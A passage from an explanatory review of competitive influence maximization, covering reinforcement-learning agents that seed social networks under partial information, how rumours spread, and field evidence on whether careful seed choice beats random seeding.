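Suppose α is 0.2 and Ana is certain that the answer is 0, but all her contacts have guessed 1. If she guesses 0, she earns 0.2 × 0.1 for being right and loses 0.8 × 0.2 for disagreeing, a total of −0.14. If she guesses 1, she loses 0.04 for being wrong and earns 0.08 for agreeing, a total of 0.04. Lying therefore earns her more than honesty or silence. In this situation, lying earns the most in a single step whenever α is below one third, and honesty does so only when α is above two thirds.

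The users learned with a version of PPO in which each improves its own policy. The program could train 1,000 of them in 35 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers randomly swapped the labels 0 and 1 for each user so that users couldn't agree in advance to all guess 0. Any agreement had to come from communication during the game.

The researchers ran the model on networks of 1,000 people from the machine-learning community on Bluesky, 475 members of the US Congress on X, and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. A strong wish to conform reduced accuracy in the two social media networks and led more users to guess against their own beliefs. In the Hadza network, some conformity helped more people guess correctly by midway through the game, because it encouraged uncertain people to stop waiting. This advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had guessed.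 On Bluesky, only 14% of users received a hint, and conforming users without one tended to guess immediately, so their guesses may have outweighed those of users with hints.

To test for an equilibrium, Seier and colleagues retrained one randomly chosen user from scratch while keeping everyone else's behaviour fixed. They repeated this for three users and found that the average reward could rise by up to 20%, with the largest gains when users cared strongly about the truth. The population had therefore settled into stable behaviour without reaching an equilibrium. They reply that equilibria don't reliably predict human behaviour either. This defence is fair for a model of ordinary users but weaker for a model of rival campaigns, because a defender needs to know how much an adaptable opponent could gain.

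DRIM's campaigns learn while its users follow a fixed rule, and the choice of rule can change the true party's total from 794 to 5. In Seier and colleagues' model, users instead learn their own rules from simple incentives, and nobody tries to manipulate them. False beliefs can still spread, because even honest people with the same incentives may copy one another's mistakes.

The model by Seier and colleagues can't yet show which of DRIM's opinion models is the most realistic. They compared how much attention their simulated users gave one another with how often real Bluesky users liked one another's posts, and found the best match when α was 0.2. The same comparison worked poorly for Congress, where members may also want influence or a good reputation. Likes indicate whom people notice, but testing DRIM's opinion models would require data on how people's beliefs change after they hear true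 and false messages in different orders.

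## How does a hidden part of the network change the play?

Most of the agents described so far can see every link in the graph. A tram campaign would usually know much less. It might have a list of the town's users but not of their contacts, and it might learn that someone had changed sides only when that person posted about it. A campaign can lack four kinds of information:

- The links between users. Ali and colleagues hide nearly all of them at the start, Zhang and colleagues hide up to 30%, and Niu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SP-GCRL*, remove half.
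- Users' current opinions. Meirom, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks*, study an agent that finds out who has adopted a message only when users reveal it.
- The strength of influence between users. In the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, one campaign doesn't know which links are hostile. Khim, Jog and Loh hide the whole rule by which messages spread.
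- The rival's seeds or strategy. Bharathi, Kempe and Salek's guarantee covers a party that knows only how likely each choice of rival seeds is, and Lin considers rivals whose strategy is unknown.

An experiment that hides one kind of information about the network usually leaves the others visible. Ali's agent starts out knowing almost none of the links but always knows roughly what share of users are still inactive. DRIM's agents may miss some links, but they can look up how certain each user is and how often each one reads and shares messages. The results therefore show how much one gap hinders an agent that knows nearly everything else.

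### Probing or seeding

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, an agent can use its turn to seed a user or to probe several users, discovering their links. Their example has 13 users, two parties and two rounds. In each round, a party can either seed one user or probe two, and the links of four users are known from the start. If both parties seed in both rounds, party A ends up with six users and party B with three. If both probe in the first round, A discovers a better-connected user to seed in the second, and ends up with nine users to B's four. Both parties win more users this way, even though each places one seed instead of two.

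Both parties probe in this example, so neither falls behind. If one party probes while its rival seeds immediately, it starts spreading its opinion later than the rival. In the earlier example, where every new supporter persuades two more people, seeding a user in the second of five rounds instead of the first cuts the total from 31 people to 15. A round of probing is then worthwhile only if it finds a seed more than twice as good as the best one already known.

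The agent probes the network with a method called Jump-Crawl. At each step, it either jumps to a random user or crawls along a known link from a visited user to one of their contacts. Visiting a user reveals all their contacts. Jumps find separate parts of the network, while crawls tend to find popular users because more links lead to them.

The main experiments last ten rounds. In each round, a party either seeds one user or probes ten. Messages travel along all links, including those neither party has discovered. The rival follows a fixed rule of alternating between probing and seeding the user with the most known links. The table shows the average number of users the first party activated when it could initially see 0.1% of users and their links. In the Facebook network, that is about four people.

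| Network | Most links, no probing | Alternate probing and most links | Trained agent | Trained agent that sees every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 8 | 43 | 30 | 2,432 |
| Computers in a file-sharing network | 15 | 24 | 31 | 200 |
| Co-authors in relativity research | 8 | 14 | 21 | 72 |

Among the methods that saw only part of the network, the trained agent did best on two networks but lost to the alternating rule on Facebook. Ali and colleagues found that when visibility was low, the agent probed only once on Facebook, while the alternating rule probes in half of the rounds. Letting each party probe 20 users per turn raised the agent's totals to 44 and 27 on the other two networks. On Facebook, the agent still won only 28 users, against 54 for the alternating rule.

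Part of the reason may be the code that describes the agent's situation. One digit represents the share of unexplored users and stays at 3 as long as that share is above 60%. Even nine rounds of probing ten users each would explore less than 3% of the Facebook network, so this digit could never change. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate repeats that action until the code changes, so it can't learn to alternate if probing leaves the whole code unchanged.

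Every method did better when it started with more known links. With 3% of users visible, the agent won 135 users on Facebook, 83 on the file-sharing network and 47 on the co-author network. The alternating rule won 124, 29 and 16. On the last two networks, the alternating rule did worse than seeding by known links without any probing, because it gave up half its seeds to find links that were now less useful. The right amount of probing depends on the network, which is a reason to have the agent learn it.

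The gap between 30 and 2,432 users on Facebook probably overstates the effect of missing links because of the game's rules. The rule that never probes could place ten seeds, yet it ended with only eight users on average. This suggests that a party can seed only users whose links it has already discovered, and that this one ran out of them. A real campaign with a list of all users could message some at random, which can work nearly as well as careful selection in some settings. The paper's random rule doesn't test this, because it too chooses from the discovered part of the graph. The paper also doesn't state how much of the network the rival could see when it played the all-seeing agent. If the rival still saw very little, that also helped the agent reach 2,432 users.

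Training an agent this way took more than 30 hours per network. Ali and colleagues also trained one on a roundworm's network of 297 nerve cells and used it unchanged on the three larger networks. It took under nine hours to train and won 23, 30 and 20 users when starting from the lowest visibility, close to the totals for agents trained on each network. Some of what an agent learns about when to probe therefore seems to carry over, though these totals are too small for a large difference to show.

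### When the strength of influence changes

In the results above, each user's incoming links have equal weights that add up to 1, so no single contact has much influence on a user who has 50. Ali and colleagues then gave every link a weight of 0.4 without retraining the agents, and messages travelled much further. With these weights, a single contact persuades about 40% of users, and three contacts on the same side persuade anybody, because no threshold is above 1.

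| Network | Trained agent, 0.1% of users visible | Trained agent, 3% visible | Most links without probing, 3% visible | Agent that sees every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 1,052 | 1,468 | 1,639 | 2,632 |
| Computers in a file-sharing network | 107 | 279 | 171 | 452 |
| Co-authors in relativity research | 1,428 | 2,508 | 2,411 | 1,510 |

In the co-author network, the all-seeing agent did worse than an agent that started with 3% of users visible, and worse than a simple rule with the same partial view. Extra information can't reduce the best possible result against a rival that follows a fixed rule, because an agent can always ignore it. The all-seeing agent must therefore have used its information badly. It had learned which heuristics work when influence is weak, and had trained for only 20,000 games, compared with 100,000 for the agent with a partial view.

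In this test, hidden links affected the agent's total far less than the weights did. Under the original weights, revealing every link among the co-authors raised the total from 21 to 72. Changing the weights, without revealing any links, raised it from 21 to 1,428. That larger increase came from a more persuadable population, not from better information. A campaign could therefore know every link in a network and still have little idea how far its message would spread.

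### Hiding up to 30% of the links

Zhang and colleagues tested DRIM with much more of the graph visible, revealing a random 70% to 100% of the links. By comparison, an agent that starts with 0.1% of Facebook's users sees about 0.2% of the links, and one that starts with 3% sees about 6%. Neither set of experiments covers the range between about 6% and 70%.

The three DRIM papers describe the effect differently:

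- In the first 2024 paper, which used the email network, Zhang and colleagues call their method robust when links are missing. They report that DRIM's results stayed comparable to those of C-STORM, while the results of C-STORM and STORM fluctuated as visibility rose.
- In the 2024 Facebook paper, Zhang and colleagues find that all methods gained from seeing more links. DRIM overtook the others only when at least 85% of links were visible.
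- In 2025, Zhang and colleagues find that every method improved between 70% and 100% on all three networks, with a steep gain between 90% and 100%. They conclude that the agents are highly sensitive to visibility.

"Robust" and "sensitive" need not contradict each other, because a method can outperform its competitors at 90% visibility and still do much worse than it does at 100%. But the Facebook result supports the claim of robustness only for networks with few missing links, since DRIM did not outperform its competitors below 85% visibility.

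The steep gain from the last tenth of the links is harder to explain, and the papers give no reason for it. If 10% of links disappear at random, a user with 700 links still shows about 630 and a user with 100 still shows about 90, so a heuristic that ranks users by links would mostly pick the same people. The papers say that links are hidden when the agent observes its state, but they don't make clear whether the heuristics also rank users on the reduced graph. If only the state changes, performance may drop because the agents see unfamiliar numbers and choose the wrong heuristic.

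### What is one-sided knowledge worth?

In all these DRIM tests, both parties miss the same links. Zhang and colleagues note that any gain in visibility also helps the false party. The true party's result therefore reflects both the benefit of seeing more of the network and the harm of facing a better-informed rival.

A group of ten users shows how misleading this can be. One user is a hub linked to the other nine. The two parties each seed one user at the same time. A party that sees the links picks the hub, while a party that doesn't picks someone at random. If both seed the same user, they split the group evenly. If only one party seeds the hub, that party wins nine users and its rival keeps one. The table gives the true party's average.

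| | False party sees the links | False party doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| True party sees the links | 5 | 8.6 |
| True party doesn't | 1.4 | 5 |

The true party averages 5 users when neither party can see the links. That average rises by 3.6 if only the true party can see them, falls by 3.6 if only its opponent can, and stays at 5 if both can. An experimenter who compared only the two 5s in the table might conclude that links don't matter. DRIM's tests make this kind of comparison, so to measure the value of one-sided knowledge, the researchers would need to hide links from one party at a time.

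Chakraborty and colleagues made such a comparison for hostile links. The informed campaign had an advantage, but this could turn into a loss once the rival copied its caution. The value of private knowledge about the network therefore also depends on how much a campaign reveals by using it.

### Sampling the graph before seeding

A campaign can also explore the network before choosing seeds. Wilder and colleagues developed ARISEN, a method of this kind, in 2018. *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018) describes how it finds seeds when nobody has mapped the network and surveying everyone would take too long.

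ARISEN first picks possible seeds at random. From each one it takes a random walk, moving from a user to one of their contacts, then to one of that person's contacts, and so on. It uses the visited users to estimate the average number of links in the surrounding community, and from that the community's size. It then draws the actual seeds at random, with probabilities designed to place them in the largest communities.

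Estimating a community's size from its members' links works if the chance that two members know each other is about the same in every community. If that chance is 10%, each member has about 30 links in a community of 300 and about 10 in a community of 100. The method could overestimate the size of a small club in which everyone knows everyone, because its members would also have many links.

Wilder and colleagues prove that ARISEN approximates the influence possible with a full map, using a number of queries that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. If the power were two, a network of four million users would need only about three times as many queries as the town's 4,000. But ARISEN proved difficult to use in practice. A random walk among people is slow, since someone has to find and interview each contact before learning whom to look for next. According to *Artificial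 Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019), which deals with social networks of homeless young people, this difficulty led to a simpler method called CHANGE.

CHANGE relies on the friendship paradox, the fact that people's contacts have more contacts on average than they do. In the town's group of 7, the hub is linked to the other six users, who have no other links. Picking a user at random finds the hub with probability 1/7, but asking that user to name a contact finds it with probability 6/7, because six of the seven users know only the hub. A campaign can therefore find well-connected people by asking a few questions, without a map of the network.

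ARISEN and CHANGE follow rules that their designers wrote. In *Influence maximization in unknown social networks* (2019), Kamarthi and colleagues instead train a reinforcement-learning agent to decide which users to sample. Ali's agent learns when to sample but leaves the choice of users to Jump-Crawl. An agent could in principle learn to make both decisions.

These sampling methods assume that no rival will act during the sampling. A health worker who interviews people for two weeks before choosing seeds starts later but can still persuade the same people. In a tram campaign, a rival may seed the hubs during those two weeks.

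### Learning from what seeds do

If a campaign seeds Nora and sees which of her contacts pass the message on, it learns something about those contacts and how much they listen to her. Researchers call this local feedback, since the campaign observes only what happens near its seeds. Niu and colleagues cite Feng, Tan and Cautis's *Influence Maximization via Graph Neural Bandits* (2024) as a method that learns from repeated choices when knowledge of the links is limited. A bandit method tries several options, keeps a running estimate of how well each one works, and gradually favours those that do well.

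Feedback that covers only a seed's direct contacts can miss what happens further away. In the earlier example with five users, Ben can persuade Dev and Dev can persuade Eli, each with probability 1/2. A campaign that counts only direct responses would average half a response from seeding either Ben or Dev, so the two would look equally good. But Ben's message can also reach Eli through Dev, so his expected spread is 1.75 users, compared with 1.50 for Dev. The campaign would not discover this difference, however many times it repeated the seeding, unless it also saw what Dev's contacts did.

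Borkar and Reiffers-Masson's planner avoids the problem by observing conversations throughout the network, but few outside campaigns could watch that closely.

### Acting without knowing who is persuaded

Even with a complete map of the network, a campaign may not know who already supports it. Meirom and colleagues point out that a marketer can tell that a message has worked only if the person signals it, for example by using a coupon code. In their model, each user who has adopted the message has some probability of revealing this at each step. An attempt to seed someone can also fail. The agent sees past interactions between users and the probability that each interaction transmitted the message.

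The agent has to infer who has adopted its message from who clicks and who doesn't. Suppose Dev had a 50% chance of adopting the tram campaign's message, and supporters click on one of its posts with probability 0.2 in each round. If Dev hasn't clicked after three rounds, the chance that he is a supporter falls to about 34%. But if Eli clicks, and Dev is the only person who could have passed him the message, the campaign can be sure that Dev adopted it and that Ben or Cleo did so earlier.

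Information about one user can therefore change the agent's beliefs about others several links away, even though the message moves one link at a time. Meirom and colleagues handle this with two neural networks. One follows the spread of the message by updating each user from their direct contacts, and the other carries new information across longer distances. The agent combines the results into a score for each user and uses the scores to choose its seeds. Like DRIM, the agent learns by PPO.

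The same agent can decide whom to test in an epidemic, and the paper uses this case to explain why the most likely carrier isn't always the best target. Suppose a hub with 10 contacts is probably infected and may have infected a hub with 40 contacts. The agent can test only one of them, and a hub that tests positive is quarantined. Let p be the chance that the infection has reached the larger hub. By the paper's formula, the agent should test the larger hub if 2p is at least 1 + 10/40, which means p is at least 0.625. Otherwise, it should test the smaller one. Anyone trying to contain a rumour faces the same trade-off between acting where the rumour probably is and acting where it would do the most damage.

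Meirom and colleagues report that their agent outperformed existing methods on both problems, often by a wide margin, but it had no rival. When two campaigns compete, Dev's silence could mean that nobody has reached him or that the opponents have already won him over, and each case calls for a different response. DRIM and Ali's agent avoid this uncertainty because the simulation shows which side each user is on.

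### Learning on half a graph

Niu and colleagues designed SP-GCRL for a single campaign that has to work with an incomplete graph and can't fill in the gaps. They randomly removed half of the links and half of the users' recorded features from eight networks, the largest with 11.6 million users. The agent then chose 10 to 50 seed users.

The main idea is to train embeddings that don't depend on any particular link. The program makes two altered copies of the visible graph. For one copy, it finds a backbone of reliable routes between important users and deletes links at random outside that backbone. For the other, it identifies users whose messages can reach many people within a few steps, protects their features, and deletes links at random from the whole graph. It then uses contrastive learning, which adjusts the embeddings so that each user's two versions resemble each other and differ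 from everyone else's. If Nora's embedding stays nearly the same when some of her links are deleted, it should also be useful when some were missing from the start. A Q-network then uses the embeddings to choose seeds.

SP-GCRL reached more users than the methods it was compared with in nearly every test. On a network of 5,908 politicians' pages, its advantage over the next-best method was about 14% with ten seeds but less than 1% with 50. On Advogato, a network of 6,551 users who rated how much they trusted each other, it reached about 3,700 users with either ten or 50 seeds. Because the extra seeds added little or nothing, Advogato is a poor test of which method chooses seeds better.

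Niu and colleagues also tested a version without the two copies and the contrastive training. It reached about 3% to 5% fewer users on two of the smaller networks, and about 20% fewer on the network of politicians' pages with 50 seeds. This is the best evidence that the training helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

The paper doesn't compare its results with results on the full graph, so they rank the methods without showing how much the missing half reduced their performance. It also doesn't make clear whether the simulated messages could still use the deleted links, as they can in Ali's experiments. If they couldn't, the agent was in effect working on a complete network with fewer links.

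Deleting links at random is also a mild way to hide part of a network. Niu and colleagues name privacy rules and limits on platforms' interfaces among the reasons real data are incomplete, and these don't remove links evenly. If half of all links disappear at random, a user with 700 links still shows about 350 and is easy to recognise as a hub. If that user makes their contact list private, most of the 700 may vanish at once. An agent that copes well with random gaps could still miss the most important person in the network.

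### Guessing where the rival will seed

A campaign may have a good guess about its rival's plans, but it rarely knows them exactly. *Analyzing Competitive Influence Maximization Problems with Partial Information* (Lin and Lui, 2015) develops approximation methods for a party with incomplete information about its competitors.

The blocking game with groups of 7 and 5 shows how much such information can help. If the true party knows nothing about the false party's plans, it can hold its average loss to about 2.9 users by choosing at random which group to guard. If it learns that the false party will attack the larger group with probability 0.8, it should guard that group every time, which reduces its average loss to 0.2 × 5, or one user. Knowing the target for certain would reduce the loss to zero, so a fairly reliable guess provides about two thirds of the benefit of certainty.

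But this holds only while the false party keeps its habit. If it learns that the true party always guards the larger group, it can attack the smaller one and win five users every time. The true party would then do worse than if it had ignored the guess and chosen at random. An agent that trains against only one type of rival takes the same risk.

### Who can see what in 2026?

The company that runs a platform has a record of the whole network and of who saw, opened and shared each post. It can estimate how strongly users influence one another and run experiments to check its estimates. But it has to infer what people believe from what they do, and it may not know which accounts a campaign has recruited.

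Outsiders see much less on the largest platforms. Facebook stopped letting apps collect data about users' friends in 2015. In 2024 its owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow public posts. In 2023 X ended the free access that academics had used to collect follower networks, and a year later it hid users' likes from other people. An outside campaign can still probe slowly by looking at public profiles one at a time, and it can measure the response to its own posts.

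Bluesky, by contrast, uses an open protocol that publishes users' follows, posts, likes and reposts as public records, so anyone with enough storage can collect the graph. Seier and colleagues could therefore check their simulated users against real Bluesky users' likes. The records don't include who read a post without reacting, so the strength of influence between users is much harder to estimate than the links between them.

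| Observer | Links | Users' opinions | Strength of influence | Rival's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform itself | All | Inferred from posts and behaviour | Measurable from views and responses | Partly detectable from account data |
| An outsider on X or Facebook | Fragments | Public posts | Responses to its own posts | Guesses from public posts |
| Anyone on Bluesky | All public follows | Public posts and likes | Visible reactions, but not views | Guesses from public activity |

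DRIM assumes that both sides see the network equally well, which fits two campaigns on Bluesky reasonably well because both could download the same links. An outside campaign on Facebook is closer to Ali's agent but, unlike that agent, can't tell what share of users remain undecided. If Facebook tries to contain that campaign, one side knows more about the network than the other, as in the group of ten where only one party can find the hub.

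## How much does the choice of seeds matter on real platforms?

Mapping a network helps a campaign only if better seeds carry its message further among real people. Many of the agents described so far competed on real networks, but only in simulation. The simulations assume that their rule for how contacts influence each other is correct, that links determine who sees a message, and that a message can change the opinions of the people it reaches. Field experiments and platform data offer some evidence on all three assumptions.

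### When one contact isn't enough

The ranking of seeds can reverse in a complex contagion, where people need to hear a message from several contacts. Suppose everyone in the town needs to hear from two supporters of the tram before joining them, and the campaign has two seeds. If one seed is a hub with 100 contacts who don't know each other and the second is somewhere else, each contact hears from only one supporter, and nobody joins. Two seeds in a club of 12 people who all know each other would win over the other ten immediately.

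The message can leave the club only if some outsider knows at least two members. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) shows that such a connection may carry the message in only one direction, even if every friendship is mutual. Suppose Rosa and Will from the club are both friends with Vera from the choir, and know nobody else in the choir. If the whole club supports the tram, Vera hears from two people and starts to support it too. If the whole choir supports it instead, Rosa and Will each hear only from Vera, so neither starts to support it.

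In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) therefore score users by how far a message can travel from their neighbourhood when each person needs several contacts to persuade them. They simulated messages spreading on 74 friendship networks of American adolescents, starting each time with the chosen user and just enough of that user's contacts to persuade others. When people needed between two and six contacts, messages spread clearly further from the users with the highest scores than from those with the most links. When one contact was enough, every method reached everybody. Their comparison rescales the results for each network, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how many more adolescents the better one reached.

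Real people seem more likely to share something when they see it from several sources. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues ran 39 automated Twitter accounts that looked human and attracted about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several of the accounts. The accounts then spread eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu shots. If each exposure had the same independent effect, three posts from one account would work as well as one post from each of three accounts. The retweets better matched a model in which the chance of retweeting depends on how many separate accounts a user sees the hashtag from, and rises steeply around a threshold.

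However, the researchers didn't randomly assign followers to several of these accounts. People who readily follow strangers may also readily retweet them, which could produce a similar pattern. Hodas and Lerman (2014), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, found that a post's position on the screen also strongly affected whether users of Twitter and the news site Digg passed it on. Users were more likely to respond when the site showed how many of their friends had already shared the post.

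Seeding a tight group isn't always best, even if hearing from a second contact helps persuade people. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses a model in which each exposure persuades a user with probability p₁ until the user has heard from enough different contacts, and with a higher probability p₂ from then on. Suppose two contacts are enough, and each of two seeds has five contacts. If the seeds have no contacts in common, ten people hear the message once, and 10p₁ of them adopt it on average. If the seeds share all five contacts, five people hear it twice, and 5[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] of them adopt it on average.

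With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.8, the overlapping seeds win 4.2 users and the separate ones win 2. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.5, the overlapping seeds win 3.5 and the separate ones win 4, even though a second contact still makes people more receptive. Overlap wins more users in this first step only if p₂ > p₁/(1 − p₁).

Wan and colleagues compared whole networks in this way. Clustered networks outperformed random ones by 5% for only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂, even under the conditions that most favoured them. Every combination counts equally toward that 22%, but the combinations that describe opinions about a tram line might all fall in one small part of the range. A campaign would need to estimate both probabilities to know whether to concentrate its seeds or spread them out.

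### How far do real messages travel?

Most messages stop spreading too soon for a complicated seeding plan to matter. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) found that the vast majority of cascades in seven online settings were small and stopped within one step of the person who started them. Even in the largest cascades, most adopters were often direct contacts of a few dominant individuals.

If each person who shares a message leads an average of R others to share it, and R is below 1, one seed produces 1/(1 − R) sharers in total, including the seed. That is 1.25 sharers for R = 0.2 and 5 for R = 0.8. When R is small, chains are short, so a good seed is mostly someone whose own posts many people see, and a planner gains little by calculating what happens several links away.

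Cascades may stay small partly because friendships overlap. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* describes evidence that clustering limited cascades on Digg because repeated exposure had little effect. It also describes a controlled experiment by Centola in which a behaviour spread further and faster in clustered networks. The trade-off in Wan's model could explain both results if people needed less reassurance to share a news story than to adopt the behaviour in Centola's experiment.

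Large cascades are also hard to predict. Martin and colleagues reported in 2016 that their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade sizes on Twitter, despite extensive data on users, content and past success. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* treats the infectiousness of the content as the main factor in how far it spreads, and a campaign can't change that infectiousness by picking different seeds.

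The timing of a spread is easier to forecast than where it will go. Sprague and House (2017), in *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, used a complex contagion model to predict when the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity fad, would peak and how long it would last. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and McCormick show that a small mistake about who the first seed was can greatly change the predicted locations of a message, even when a forecaster can estimate how contagious it is. This is a particular problem for a true party that wants to place its seeds in the path of a rumour.

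Planners can also be wrong about how strongly people influence each other. In *Social influence maximization under empirical influence models*, Aral and Dhillon (2018) used six real and six artificial networks and assigned each user a level of influence over others and a level of susceptibility. They arranged these traits in patterns based on earlier experiments, for instance with influential people linked to one another. They compared seeds chosen by a planner who knew the resulting link strengths with seeds chosen under common assumptions, such as a 10% chance of influence spreading along every link.

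The common assumptions reduced the spread by 21.7% on average. Only 19.8% of the seeds were the same, and the better-informed planner chose people with fewer links, whose contacts were more closely connected. Changing most of the seeds therefore changed the spread by only about a fifth, which suggests that many different sets of seeds can do fairly well. Aral and Dhillon didn't measure influence on the twelve networks, so the 21.7% is the loss from wrong assumptions in simulation, and the loss on a real platform could be larger or smaller.

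### Would a few more random seeds do as well?

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, measure the value of choosing seeds carefully by how many extra seeds a campaign would need if it picked people at random. For independent cascades on many kinds of random network, they find that either a few extra seeds are enough or even the best seeds don't spread the message far.

Which of these happens depends on how many contacts each person informs. If people have d links on average and a message passes along each with probability c, this number is about cd. If cd is above 1 in a large random network, the live links (those that would pass the message on, as in the proof of diminishing returns) join a fixed share of all users into one giant cluster and leave the others in tiny ones. A single seed anywhere in the giant cluster reaches all of it, so further seeds can add only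 tiny clusters, however well the campaign chooses them.

A single random seed may miss the giant cluster, but several seeds rarely all miss it. The table shows the average spread of random seeds in a very large network, as a share of the spread from one seed inside the giant cluster.

| cd | 1 random seed | 2 random seeds | 3 random seeds | 5 random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 53% | 68% | 85% |
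| 1.5 | 58% | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

In their 2018 draft, Akbarpour and colleagues prove a strong version of this result by comparing random seeding with an imaginary planner who knows in advance which messages will get through. The theorem requires the planner to have few seeds relative to the size of the network. If cd is above 1, random seeding does at least as well as the planner in the limit of large networks, as long as its number of extra seeds grows with the network, however slowly. If cd is 1 or less, even the planner reaches a share of the network that shrinks towards zero.

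Hubs don't necessarily change this, because their many contacts make them easy to reach through others. Suppose a hub is linked to 1,000 people who have no other links, and each link works half the time. Seeding the hub reaches about 500 people. Five random seeds probably won't include the hub, but each has a 50% chance of informing it, so at least one succeeds with probability 31/32. On average, they therefore reach about 97% as many people as seeding the hub does.

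In the draft's simulations, random seeding worked well even on networks that weren't enormous. With 1,000 users and cd = 1.5, seven random seeds came within 5% of the imaginary planner's best five. On a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 users, where each link worked 5% of the time, ten random seeds beat eleven chosen by a standard centrality measure. These results suggest that many papers on seeding agents should also compare them with a truly random rule that gets slightly more seeds.

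The result has important limits, most of which Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge:

- It can fail when people need several contacts. Two random seeds among 4,000 users will rarely share a contact, so they may persuade nobody.
- Random seeding is slower. In Indian village networks, it needed up to about 15 extra seeds to match central ones if only the first one or two steps counted, but fewer than nine if the count continued for three steps or more.
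- A campaign that wants to stop a message from spreading may need to target central people.

*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the theorem describes an average over random graphs and covers only cascades that reach a sizeable share of the network. The paper also finds that information about links matters less with ten seeds than with two, because a larger group is less likely to miss the important parts of the network.

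The theorem also covers only one campaign, and a rival can make random seeds less effective. If the opponents seed the hub that has 1,000 contacts, five random supporters around it can win nobody else, because their messages would have to pass through a hub that has already chosen a side. In DRIM's games, a false party that used "active first", which picks users almost at random, lost nearly the whole network. Extra random seeds can therefore be a poor substitute for a map of the network when a campaign has a competitor, even if they can work well when it is alone.

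A campaign can also collect a little information about the network before choosing seeds. Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, divides people into broad categories and estimates how many others an average seed from each category would reach. The campaign then picks seeds from the category with the highest estimate. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) recommends sampling some users, picking a random contact of each, and seeding the contacts with the most links. In its simulations, this usually spread a message further than the other strategies that use limited information.

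### What happened in villages and schools?

Field experiments can test seeding without assuming a diffusion model. In a trial published in 2015, Kim and colleagues distributed tickets for multivitamins and for chlorine to purify water in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They started with the best-connected 5% of people in some villages, with randomly chosen people in others, and with friends named by randomly chosen villagers in the rest. People redeemed about 74% of the multivitamin tickets where the seeds were named friends, 66% where they were chosen at random, and 61% where they were the best-connected villagers. For chlorine, the rate was around 55% under all three methods.

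Seeding the users with the most links, a heuristic used in almost every simulated contest, did no better than random choice in this trial. Asking people to name a friend, as the sampling method CHANGE does, worked best for one product.

Choosing central people mattered more in Malawi. For *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, Benyishay and colleagues trained farmers in 200 villages to use a new agricultural technology. In some villages, they chose the farmers using simple or complex contagion models. In others, they used distances between homes as a substitute for network data, or a government adviser chose. Targeting central farmers helped the technology spread, and many farmers seemed to need to learn from several people before adopting it. But Akbarpour and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the study, point out that the technology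 spread very little beyond the first farmers under any of the methods. A large relative advantage could therefore mean only a few more adopters.

Counting how many extra random seeds would match targeting makes its benefit easier to compare with its cost. In simulations based on field studies of microfinance in India and weather insurance in China, Akbarpour and colleagues found that fewer than three extra random seeds could replace targeting. They cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000, or nearly $1,600 per village. For a health programme, training three more people may well be cheaper than such a survey. A platform's owner already has the network data, so targeting could be the better choice there.

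Seeding can also change the network itself. Derksen and Souza (2025), in *Who Knows?*, gave one fifth of the students at boarding schools in Malawi exclusive access to an online source of information. By the end, these students had more connections than the others, because other students formed and kept friendships that gave them access to the information. Simulations of seeding contests usually fix the links in advance, or change them for reasons unrelated to the seeds, so they leave out the possibility that a seed with useful information may become a hub after it is chosen.

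### Who sees a post in a ranked feed?

Villagers mostly hear things from people they know, but users of a large platform see what its ranking program puts in their feed. When Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023, it said about half of the posts in its main feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. In November 2025 a US federal court found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends.

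Suppose Nora has 2,000 followers and the feed shows her post to 100 of them. Omar has 50 followers, but the feed recommends his post to 3,000 strangers. An agent that ranks users by links would rate Nora 40 times higher than Omar, even though his post reaches 30 times as many people. Feeds often favour posts that attract quick reactions, so a seed whose followers respond immediately may be a better choice than one with a larger but indifferent audience.

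In diffusion-model terms, the probability on a link is the chance that the feed shows a post multiplied by the chance that the viewer responds. The platform can change the first factor at any time. Recommendations also create temporary links between strangers that no follower graph contains. Even a complete follower graph can therefore be a poor guide to who will see a message.

Advertising weakens the connection further, because a campaign can pay to reach undecided voters directly. Rivals then compete for space in people's feeds instead of for hubs. A campaign still gains if voters share its advertisement, but it no longer depends on a chain of friends to reach them.

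Feeds can alter the follower graph too. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved to the ranked feed began following more accounts run by conservative activists, and kept following them even if they later turned the ranking off. Their views on some political issues also became more conservative. Moving people from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

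Changing the order of posts can affect feelings within days. In a 2025 *Science* study, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to political opponents changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment measured how far a seeded message spreads, but both show that the company controlling the feed has influence that the seeding contests leave out, since only the two parties act in them.

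### Does seeing a message change anyone's opinion?

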